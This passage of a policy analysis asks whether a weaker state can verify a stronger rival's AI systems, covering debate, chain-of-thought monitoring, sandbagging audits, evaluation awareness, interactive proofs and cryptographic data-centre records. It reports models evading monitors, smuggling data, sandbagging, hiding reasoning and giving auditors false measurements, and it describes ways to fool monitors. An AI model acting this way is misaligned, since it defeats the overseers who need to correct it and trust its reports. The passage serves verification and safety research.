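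Adding more judges helped people more than it helped AI models. Combining human verdicts in a confidence-weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. Discussion among seven copies of the same model did not help, while discussion in a panel of different models raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of identical models, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. This supports the earlier point about variety among inspectors. Running many copies of one model is unlikely to help W much, though the gain from mixing models was also modest.

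Formats other than debate may suit very weak judges better. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the accuracy of the weakest judges by 6.3% on average but lowered that of two stronger groups by 3.7% and 2.8%. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used a judge's verdicts to train the debating models and found that a weakened judge was much less robust than a normal one. Letting the first debater reply to its critic recovered most of the trained model's lost accuracy. Elasky and colleagues, who did no training, found that such replies made no measurable difference.

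All of these methods need a strong AI that has a reason to expose a false claim. In an experiment, the researcher supplies that AI. In an inspection, the strongest AIs belong to S, and if S supplied both debaters, the two could stage an argument and let the false side win. Engels and colleagues mention this kind of collusion as a limitation of their debates. W could use its own AI as the critic, but it would be about as able as the judge, and in Elasky's experiments such a critic added nothing. A third state with a strong AI could provide a better critic, if W trusted that state.

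### Monitoring what a stronger agent does

An inspector could also watch a model at work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, describes a prototype experiment in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). An AI agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing another, and a second model, the monitor, reviews the agent's actions and flags any that do not fit the ordinary task. METR reports in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that the relative strength of the two models affected how accurately the monitor detected the hidden tasks.

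The monitor may also be able to read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act or answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper by a large group of researchers from companies, universities and government institutes, describes this as a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. It could be especially valuable to a weaker monitor, which might understand a written plan that it could not have devised itself.

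*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a person could follow a model's written reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything needed to reach the answer. Several leading models scored highly. However, the test measured how models reason by default, and the researchers warned that it could not replace tests against models that try to evade monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold for this kind of monitoring to work. One is that the written reasoning adds to what the monitor could learn from the model's actions.

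### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to write down incriminating information. In the standard tests, GPT-5.6 Sol monitored Astra by answering questions about what it had done. This is one of the few published cases in which a developer has tested how well an older model can oversee its newest one.

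OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes most of the decline in these tests to shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, much of the difference disappeared. But its actions were easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, partly because Astra was sometimes clumsier. When both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document, Astra usually put them in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while Sol hid them in captions and image data.

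The change in control was much larger. OpenAI gave the models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among chains of thought of similar length (750 to 1,250 tokens, or word fragments), Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and the still older GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and still gave the right answer. A model with this much control can produce reasoning that looks innocent, and an inspector that relies on the text would have no way to tell whether it is.

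How well the monitors did depended on what they could see. In one set of tests, OpenAI told Astra to secretly sabotage its systems while doing a normal coding task. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that saw only its reasoning, but a sensitive monitor that saw both the reasoning and the actions caught almost everything. In one of the exceptions, Astra redirected some requests to an unmonitored copy of a model and presented the change, alongside real work, as a permitted test. The monitor accepted the explanation. S could use a similar cover story for a forbidden workload at a declared site.

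In another test, Astra followed instructions to break into a decoy system. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning caught every successful attack until OpenAI told Astra that such a monitor was watching. Astra then wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of the attacks, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. A monitor that had the full record still caught every attack.

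Even the full record helped little in detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. A deliberate wrong answer looks much like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning recognised fewer than 11% of the sabotaged answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably.

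OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside unrelated text. When Astra had to solve hard mathematics problems in secret during a coding job, a monitor with the full record always noticed. But this protection covers only tasks that are too hard for Astra to do without writing out its reasoning, and that set of tasks is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that without written reasoning, Astra can solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

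OpenAI stresses that most of these results come from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that without such instructions Astra breaks safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is reassuring for a developer worried about what its model might do unprompted, but not for W, because S could give the same instructions.

### From the laboratory to a rival state

OpenAI's best results came from monitors that could read all the actions, tool outputs and written reasoning. S is unlikely to give W similar access, since a full record of its AI systems' work would include military projects and commercial secrets. Even the outside evaluators OpenAI invited to test Astra had limited time and only partial access to its reasoning. W would probably receive samples, summaries or hardware measurements. The experiments suggest that a monitor's recognition rate can fall sharply when it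 loses part of the record.

Laboratory experiments also differ from inspections because the developer is on the monitor's side. It keeps the logs, chooses the tasks and knows which runs contain a violation, and the model has to deceive the monitor by itself. In an inspection, the developer is part of the inspected state. S's engineers could edit the logs, have a second model write harmless-looking reasoning for the first, or train a model until its reasoning reveals nothing. They could also choose a design whose reasoning nobody can read. Fortune (2026) reports that safety researchers were alarmed by Astra's use of looped Transformers, an architecture that could lead other companies to build models with completely opaque reasoning. OpenAI is fairly confident that the architecture did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. OpenAI also treats readable reasoning as something to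 preserve, whereas a government planning to cheat would want its model's reasoning to be unreadable.

In some respects, the experiments are harder on the overseer than an inspection would be. A Guard usually sees one text and gives one verdict, whereas W can ask follow-up questions, compare the text with physical evidence and ask people to look at doubtful cases. A secret training run also lasts much longer than a coding task, which gives S's AI more chances to make a mistake. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra tended to give away its hidden task when it reasoned for longer.

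The numbers are also not ready for use in a treaty. The strongest model in the four games was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, well behind the models OpenAI was testing in September 2026. Engels and colleagues told their models to deceive but did not train them to, and a state could do both. There is also little practical experience to draw on. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols such as debate in production, although companies do monitor their agents.

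W would also find it hard to measure its recognition rate. OpenAI can count what its monitors miss because it planted the violations itself. W can run such trials only against its own models, which are weaker than the ones it needs to catch, so it would have to extrapolate across the capability gap, as Engels and colleagues did. It could ask S to plant test violations with its best AI before the agreement takes effect, but S would have a strong incentive to keep its most effective ways of hiding violations out of the trial.

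## Can a weaker inspector measure what a rival's AI can do?

If an agreement limits what AI models are able to do, W has to test S's models, and the results could be misleading in three ways. S might submit one model and use another. It might submit the right model but arrange for it to do badly. Or the model might pass W's hardest tasks, leaving W unable to tell how much more it could do. Having a weaker AI hardly affects W's ability to spot a substitute, but it makes it much harder to judge whether a score reflects the model's real ability and to set hard enough tasks.

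### Matching the tested model to the one in use

S could run the test in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and keeps its data private. Scher and Thiergart explain how this could identify a model. The chip computes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that is tied to the model's code and parameters but doesn't reveal them, and signs it with a secret key stored in the chip. It does the same when S runs the model in ordinary use, and if the two fingerprints match, S used the same model both times. Inspectors could also connect the model to a declared training run by re-running parts of the training and comparing the resulting parameters.

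W doesn't need good AI for this, since any computer can compare two fingerprints, but it does need to trust the chip. If S extracted the secret key, it could sign a fingerprint for a model the chip never ran. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its version of the technology to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that current AI chips have had too little real-world testing for anyone to be confident in them. S would own the building, so it would have plenty of time to take the chips apart. In late 2024, when they wrote, the feature also worked on only one H100 chip at a time, while large models run on many. They estimated that a usable matching system would take one to four years, and they were unsure whether existing chips could ever be secure enough.

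Developers also often change a model between outside testing and release, so the released model would not exactly match the tested one. A secure log could show that the changes were small, but a little extra training can sometimes greatly change performance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. W would therefore need a new match, and often a new test, for each version.

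Even with a perfect match, S could have a better model on chips outside the scheme. To rule that out, W has to account for S's chips and look for undeclared sites.

### Sandbagging

GPT-6 Astra sandbagged (deliberately underperformed) when told to, but a model may also sandbag without being told to. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)*, by Apollo Research, reports that GPT-5 sometimes underperformed in tests to avoid having capabilities removed. In other scenarios, it gave auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations.

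Researchers use auditing games, in which one team hides something in a model and another team looks for it, to study how to catch such behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform in tests. It gave some models odd but harmless habits as a distraction. A blue team, which did not know how the red team had trained the models, had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

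In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations, the numbers a model computes internally. In the second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. The table shows how confident the team was that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Confidence after phase one | Confidence after phase two |
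|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on one kind of task | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it declared Cedar the only model fit to deploy, because Cedar's deliberate mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Yew was a weak model that the red team had padded to look larger, so the blue team expected more from it and mistook its ordinary failures for deliberate ones. W could easily make the same mistake, since it would expect S's models to be good and would already suspect S of cheating.

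Training worked much better than observation. The blue team fine-tuned the model on one correct solution to a task, which means they trained the finished model a little further. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The team ran out of time to try it on Oak's weak task, but a later experiment raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. But harmless models sometimes improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on a science test, so the blue team kept suspecting it.

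Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. This helps W because a limit on capability doesn't require proof that anyone meant to deceive. The agreement could apply the limit to a model's score after a fixed amount of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might raise an honest state's score by a few points, but it would raise everyone else's too, and the parties could allow for that when setting the limit. They would have to avoid tasks that a model can master by copying an example. Many of the models in the game learned to play noughts and crosses almost perfectly from one example, because their opponent always made the same moves and they could copy the winning sequence.

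The method also needs a correct solution to train on. The blue team took its solutions from a stronger model, Claude Opus, but W has no model stronger than the one it is testing. Human experts could write solutions to tasks that people can do, but open-ended research may have no agreed right answer. Training on a different task isn't a dependable substitute. It helped with Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but had almost no effect on Oak, which underperformed selectively. W could instead reward the model for good attempts without showing it a solution, but this works only if W can recognise a good attempt and the model sometimes makes one.

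The game was also easier than a real inspection because its rules barred the red team from training models specifically to defeat tests of their activations. S would face no such rule. Both sandbagging models came from the same original model, and Taylor and colleagues caution that the kind of sandbagging they studied may be easier to remove than sandbagging a model arrives at through its own reasoning.

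### Hidden aims

Some agreements would also require models to have certain aims, or to lack others. A model that is supposed to obey a treaty might be secretly loyal to S, for example. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a project involving Anthropic researchers, trained 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and not to confess when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour, succeeding if any of them was right.

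The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time using only ordinary conversation. This rose to 58.0% with its best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied prompts to draw out the behaviour. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents describing their behaviour. The improvement largely disappeared for models trained on example conversations and more strongly trained against confessing.

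Tools for examining or altering the models' activations helped less. They raised the average success rate on the easier models from 40.2% to 46.9% and made almost no difference on those trained from example conversations. This was partly because the investigator sometimes neglected a tool, mistook noise for a signal or failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. Access therefore helps only as much as the inspector can use it. The investigator was also newer than the models it examined and probably more capable, an advantage W would not have over S.

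### When the model recognises the test

A model must be able to tell when it is being tested to sandbag only during tests. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it.

Some evidence suggests that models act on their awareness of being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study in which Apollo Research and OpenAI added or removed thoughts about being tested in models' written reasoning, which changed how often the models acted covertly. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed this awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the model sometimes behaved worse.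 Other studies that Donnelly and colleagues cite found only small effects. Most of this research concerns whether models behave well, not how capable they are, but a state could train its model to use the same cues to decide when to underperform.

Evaluation awareness has already made some results hard to interpret. Apollo Research had three days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI reports that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo decided that the low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way, given so much awareness and so little time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026)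 mentions another outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment for the same reason.

The rates are much lower in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), where 11 of 15 models showed awareness in their reasoning less than 5% of the time under every condition. However, these rates cover only the awareness that models put in writing. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in its written reasoning less often than Opus 4.5 did (2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%), but identified tests more often when asked afterwards (45.5%, up from 12.5%).

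A model's activations might reveal that it recognises a test even when it doesn't say so, but the results so far are discouraging. Heidari and colleagues could partly distinguish tests from real conversations using the activations of all six models they studied, but the strength of this signal hardly predicted whether a model would mention being tested. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to put a particular symbol in its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from the activations without using the symbol's meaning, and none worked reliably.

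An official inspection would be especially easy to recognise, because S would have approved the software and could learn its format. More realistic tests would help, but they are hard to build. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks to see how Astra would behave in ordinary work. Astra's reasoning still showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 0.76% in the original records, although those came from a mixture of models. W would need S's own records to build a similar test, and S would be reluctant to hand them over.

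### Setting tasks that are hard enough

Even if S submits the right model and the model does its best, W still needs tasks that are difficult enough. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR states that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, or about two working days. Developers trust METR with their models, so even an inspector with S's full cooperation could run into this limit.

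However, W may not need a full measurement. If the agreement forbids models with a time horizon above eight hours, W only has to find out whether S's model reliably exceeds that limit, not by how much. A large capability gap is then no obstacle in itself, if W has good tasks at that level and the model isn't sandbagging.

A limit set above the ability of today's models is harder to check. If the limit were tasks that take people a month, W might want 50 such tasks and three experts to attempt each, to establish how long people take. That would require 150 months of expert work, or twelve and a half years, before W tested any model. W would also have to replace any tasks that S had seen. W could save effort by choosing problems whose answers are easy to check, such as writing a program that runs, but success at these may not show how well a model can plan a research programme or a military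 campaign.

W may also fail to test for the right thing. Scher and Thiergart point out that evaluators can overlook whole categories of risk, and that some risks appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. They also doubt that anyone could prove a test had drawn out a sufficiently advanced system's full ability.

### Access that could make up for a weaker inspector

More access can partly compensate for weaker AI, but some kinds of access have much better evidence behind them than others.

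| Access | What it could add | Evidence so far | Why S might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Restores abilities that the model is holding back | Strong where a correct solution exists | W could train away safeguards or draw out abilities S keeps secret |
| Activations | May reveal deception that the answers don't show | Mixed, with false alarms | Exposes how the model works |
| Training records | Show what S trained the model to do and how earlier versions performed | The games above did not test them | Reveal methods that W could copy |

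Activations provided one of the few good clues in the first phase of the sandbagging game. Simple detectors trained to recognise dishonesty gave clearly higher readings for Cedar. But they also reacted to some of the harmless habits, and the blue team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. A weaker inspector would often be able to collect evidence like this without being able to interpret it.

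Training records may be more useful to W than the lack of evidence about them suggests. The rules of the same game barred the blue team from identifying the models the red team had started from, because comparing scores before and after the red team's changes would have helped the blue team too much. With genuine records, W could look for an ability that earlier versions had and the submitted one appears to lack. W could notice a sudden drop without an AI as capable as S's. S could falsify the records, though, so W would have to check them against other evidence, such as the results of re-running parts of the training.

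S would have reasons to refuse each of these, mainly because a rival could use the access for espionage. Scher and Thiergart think secure hardware might allow fine-tuning and similar tests without exposing the model, but both sides would have to specify exactly which code may run and what the evaluators may learn. They also consider a simpler arrangement in which inspectors work inside a data centre that both sides trust.

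Even companies that invite auditors don't yet offer this much. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its compute, and staff. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best, and they judge the top two not yet feasible. W would need something close to the highest level from a government that has more to hide than a company and more means of hiding it.

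### Signs of capability outside the laboratory

W could also look for the effects of S's models on the world. Scher and Thiergart think it may be fairly easy to estimate the ability of widely deployed models from their economic impact, the jobs they automate, or direct use. If S's companies began to automate work that, according to tests, its declared models could not do, W would have reason to doubt the test results.

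This makes cheating less attractive even if W never sees the hidden model, because S would have to give up much of the model's commercial value to keep it secret. If that reduced S's gain from cheating from 40 to 10, and S would lose 40 if caught, the detection probability needed to deter S would fall from 50% to 20%.

But S might not want to sell the model. Scher and Thiergart name AI development and cyber operations as important uses that could be hard to detect. The model's most valuable use might be helping S's researchers build its successor, which could happen entirely inside a few guarded buildings. So outside signs can show that S's models are better than they appeared in tests, but the absence of signs is weak evidence that they aren't.

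When a model is used internally in secret, Scher and Thiergart suggest relying on spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews with staff. An engineer who has seen a model's real scores can report them, and W needs no advanced AI to understand the report. S can reduce the risk of exposure by telling fewer people about the project, which will become easier if its AI systems do more of the work.

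## Can a weaker verifier check a stronger party's evidence?

A weaker inspector can use some technical evidence as easily as a whistleblower's report, because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. A person has to try many candidates to find the two prime numbers that multiply to 8,633, but one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 is right. No known method lets ordinary computers factor numbers with many hundreds of digits in a reasonable time, yet a phone can check proposed factors in an instant.

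Whether this helps W depends on whether W must find violations or S must prove compliance. To find a violation, W must search millions of S's workloads for something that S's AI has tried to hide. If the agreement obliges S to prove that it complied, S does the hard part as the prover, and W, as the verifier, checks the result. S's stronger AI may even help by making proofs easier to produce. A missing proof would count against S, as other refusals to cooperate would.

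However, the agreement can only require proofs that an honest state can give. If it requires something nobody can yet prove, a compliant state will fail along with the cheats.

### How a weak verifier can test a strong prover

Suppose W is colour-blind, and S claims that two otherwise identical balls have different colours. W hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks S whether they were swapped. S can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but has to guess if they are the same, with a half chance of being right each time. If the claim is false, S has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all 20 of 20 rounds, so W can test the claim without being able to see colour.

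Computer scientists call this kind of exchange an interactive proof. The verifier asks questions that the prover cannot predict. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but a prover trying to convince it of a false one will almost always fail, however clever it is.

The same approach can check long calculations. Take the formula

g(x, y) = 2x + y + 3xy

where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four possible results are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the total is 9. W can confirm S's total without adding up the results itself:

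1. S adds up the results over y only, which leaves the expression 7x + 1, and sends this to W. W checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1, which are 1 and 8, add up to 9.
2. W picks a random number for x, say 5. S's expression gives 36, so S now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36.
3. S sends the formula for x = 5, which is 16y + 10. W checks that 10 + 26 = 36.
4. W picks a random number for y, say 3. S's formula gives 58. W works out g(5, 3) for itself, also gets 58, and accepts the total.

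If S had claimed a total of 10, it would have had to send a false expression in the first step, because the true one gives 9. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so if W picks x at random from a million numbers, the false expression has at most a one in a million chance of giving the true value. If it gives a different value, S has to defend another false claim in the next round, and W exposes the last false claim by working out g once.

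With two variables, this saves W no effort. With 50, the sum has more than 10^15 terms, but the exchange takes only 50 rounds. If the formula is a straight line in each variable, as this one is, a false total has at most a one in 20,000 chance of surviving. (The full method uses remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small.)

In 1990, Adi Shamir built on this method to prove the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions that a verifier can settle through an interactive proof in polynomial time, which roughly means that its work grows only moderately as the question gets longer. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an astronomically long time. One example is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Shamir showed that the two classes are the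 same, so a verifier with an ordinary computer could check answers that it could never work out itself.

The theorem puts no limit on the prover's intelligence, so it holds however much more capable the prover is than the verifier. But it applies only to exact mathematical claims, and "S has no forbidden project" isn't one. The theorem also allows the honest prover unlimited computing power, which no real state has.

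### Debate between two provers

Another way to check a strong prover is to set a second one against it, as in the debate experiments described earlier. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method and formalized it mathematically.

Let H be a judge who can do only a moderate amount of work, and let q be the question. Working alone, the judge can settle only questions that are easy to answer. With one prover, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are easy to check, such as the factors of 8,633. If an opponent may reply once, the first debater, Alice, wins when

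there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Here x is Alice's argument and y is the reply of her opponent, Bob. Alice needs an argument that survives every reply Bob could make. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, provided both debaters play perfectly. Interactive proofs cover the same class, but the judge in a debate needs no algebra or random numbers.

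Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below one million, when there are 78,498. Bob asks her for the count in each half of the range, and she has to overstate at least one of them to reach her total. Bob points to a half she overstated, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's figures add up and test whether that number is prime.

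The argument assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting. In their small experiment, two debaters took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge that could see nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Irving and colleagues also expect that debate won't work if the judge falls below some minimum ability, and they don't know whether people are above it.

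Long arguments are a particular problem. As *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) recounts, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano found in 2020 that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and complicated that the honest debater had no short reply. Bob may know the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the faulty step among thousands. In the prime-counting example, he can always find the faulty step because he can count the primes in each half himself.

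Later work reduced the computation the honest debater needs. In the 2018 theory, it might have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps, which quickly becomes impossible. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side can always win with a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. Their method also covers AI systems that behave partly at random. In 2025, they proposed another format, prover-estimator debate, to avoid the problem of long arguments.

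The 2023 result is encouraging for W, which would have trouble finding a debater as strong as S's. If the debaters can break a claim down into exact steps, W's debater could win with far less computing power than S's. But a polynomial number of steps can still be very large, and few treaty disputes can be broken down this exactly.

### Machine-checked proofs

W can check a formal proof without the help of an opponent. S would write its claim in a logical language and supply a proof in which every line follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Finding the proof may take ingenuity, but a short program can check each line. W could write that program itself, and it would not matter how much cleverer S's AI was.

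In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to make AI safe in this way. They argue that people could require an AI system to prove its recommended actions are safe, even if they don't understand the system. They expect AI to make such proofs increasingly routine, and believe people can describe physical, digital and social systems precisely enough to prove things about them.

A proof about a system is only as reliable as the description of the system it is based on. The weaker verifier might receive a flawless proof that a program never sends more than 100 bytes an hour out of a building, but the proof would not cover a radio that the stronger party had left out of its description of the building. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an earlier objection by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that a safety proof based on today's physics might lose its relevance when physicists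 revise their theories. Deliberate omission is a more immediate worry for the verifier, because the stronger party has a motive to leave things out.

| Method | What W must be able to do | What the claim must be like | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof | Ask unpredictable questions and do some arithmetic | An exact mathematical question | An honest prover has enough computing power to answer |
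| Debate | Judge the last step in dispute | One that debaters can break down into steps the judge can follow | Lies are easier to refute than to defend, and one debater wants to refute them |
| Machine-checked proof | Run a small checking program | A statement in formal logic | The formal description matches the real system |

These methods can only test what follows from the evidence, so W also has to know that the evidence is genuine. Irving and colleagues point out that two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody shows the judge the coin. In a data centre, S holds all the records and could write false ones before an inspection.

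### Fixing and re-running a data centre's records

Cankaya's proposed system deals with this by fixing each record's contents as soon as the record is created. It uses commitments, the same kind of cryptographic fingerprint that can identify a tested model. Changing even one character of a file produces a completely different fingerprint.

The chips are kept in closed groups of perhaps a few hundred, and all data entering or leaving a group must pass through monitored cables.

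| Step | What happens | What W needs |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Devices called network taps copy the traffic and turn it into fingerprints, which go to both states | Simple hardware that it trusts |
| Declare | S keeps the full data and lists which job each stretch of traffic belongs to | Nothing |
| Challenge | W picks fingerprints at random, at any later time | A source of randomness |
| Match | S feeds the data behind those fingerprints into a sealed set of computers, which check that they match | Ordinary computing |
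| Re-execute | The sealed computers run the declared job again and compare the results | Computing power and exact settings |
| Screen | Software decides whether the agreement allows the job | Possibly an able inspector AI |
| Report | The computers compare verdicts and release only what both states agreed in advance | A comparison of a few bits |

The sealed environment contains at least three computer systems, one trusted by S, one by W and one by a third party. Their only outside connections are controlled links that carry challenges in and verdicts out. After a clean check, W might learn only which fingerprints the computers examined. Arms-control researchers have already built devices on this principle. One of them, CIVET, analysed radiation readings from nuclear warheads and showed inspectors only a "go" or "no go".

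S can also check that it isn't giving away secrets. It receives the same fingerprints as W and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic. If the taps sent anything extra, S would notice the difference.

Suppose S uses some of its monitored chips for a forbidden model and declares the work as answers to customers' questions. The traffic's fingerprints have already been recorded, so S can't substitute different data later. If W picks a fingerprint, S has to supply data that matches it, and the declared model must produce exactly that data when the sealed computers run it again. Even if S's AI invents a plausible story, W doesn't have to judge it, because the rerun must also reproduce the recorded bytes.

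A missing or mismatched record counts as a failed check. If the re-run gives a different result, or the computers' results don't match, the states have to investigate, because the cause may be a technical fault.

Exact re-execution is hard because computers round their numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and AI chips may add them in different orders. Cankaya would have S record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the chips divided the work, and how many requests they processed together. Only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, and it can be recorded as one whole number. With this information, Cankaya has reproduced a small model's calculations exactly on different hardware, using software that is not yet optimised for speed.

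W may also need fast commercial chips for the re-runs, and S might have tampered with them. In Cankaya's design, a simpler computer that W trusts sends those chips only the inputs, not the recorded answer. A chip that S has tampered with then can't copy the answer and has to do the calculation.

Cankaya's proposal is a working draft, and nobody has built the complete system. The design also suits inference better than training, because the chips in a large training run exchange far more data and may fill a whole site. W would have to treat that site as one closed group or tap much faster connections. Cankaya thinks governments and companies would accept a cost below 10% of the monitored hardware's value, and ideally below 1%.

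### Comparison with two other designs

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for monitoring large training runs that records the contents of the chips' memory instead of the traffic between chips. During training, each chip holds part of the model. At random times, about once every ten days in Shavit's example, the chip's built-in software saves a copy of that part and stores a fingerprint of it. S keeps a training transcript containing the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.

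When W inspects a chip, S has to produce a transcript that explains the fingerprint. Re-running the whole training would take as much computation as the original run, so W would check the transcript in other ways, such as re-running parts of the training. Shavit thinks it is plausible that S could not invent a second, innocent transcript that leads to the same fingerprint, but leaves this as an open problem. Baker and colleagues report that a state might be able to fake results that pass a partial re-run, so W would need further tests to detect fakes.

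The design also requires physical inspections, because a state with unlimited access to its chips could probably disable the recording. Inspectors would look for signs of tampering, and they would not need an AI as capable as S's to do this. Shavit estimates that with 10 million advanced chips in the world, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

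Shavit's system covers only training, and only on the chips that S agrees to monitor. Some chips would have to be exempt, because no simple method distinguishes AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Cankaya's taps need no exemptions because they record all traffic, whatever the job, but they reveal less about what happens inside each group.

Baker and colleagues combine several designs in their six layers of evidence. One layer uses security features inside the chips, as Shavit does, and another uses network taps. A third combines partial re-runs with power meters and other sensors that estimate how much computing took place. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work.

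Each layer is meant to cover all four checks that Baker and colleagues describe, from the truth of declarations to the absence of hidden data centres. A cheating state will attack the weakest check, so five ways of confirming the declarations do not make up for having no way to find a hidden site. The layers also protect each other. For example, if S used engineers to defeat the chip security, any of them could report it. For comparison, OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft.

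The human layers could start soonest. Baker and colleagues expect that it will be possible to evade the technical layers until substantial further research is done. They found plausible solutions to every weakness they identified, but engineers have yet to build or test many of those solutions.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

Cankaya's sealed environment exists because S has to show its data to a computer that W trusts. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need, because it convinces the verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The coloured-ball example works this way, since W learns that the balls differ but not which one is red.

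For an AI model, S would prove that it knows a set of private numbers, including the model's parameters, that turn a given input into a given output. W would check the proof with a fixed procedure, without seeing the parameters.

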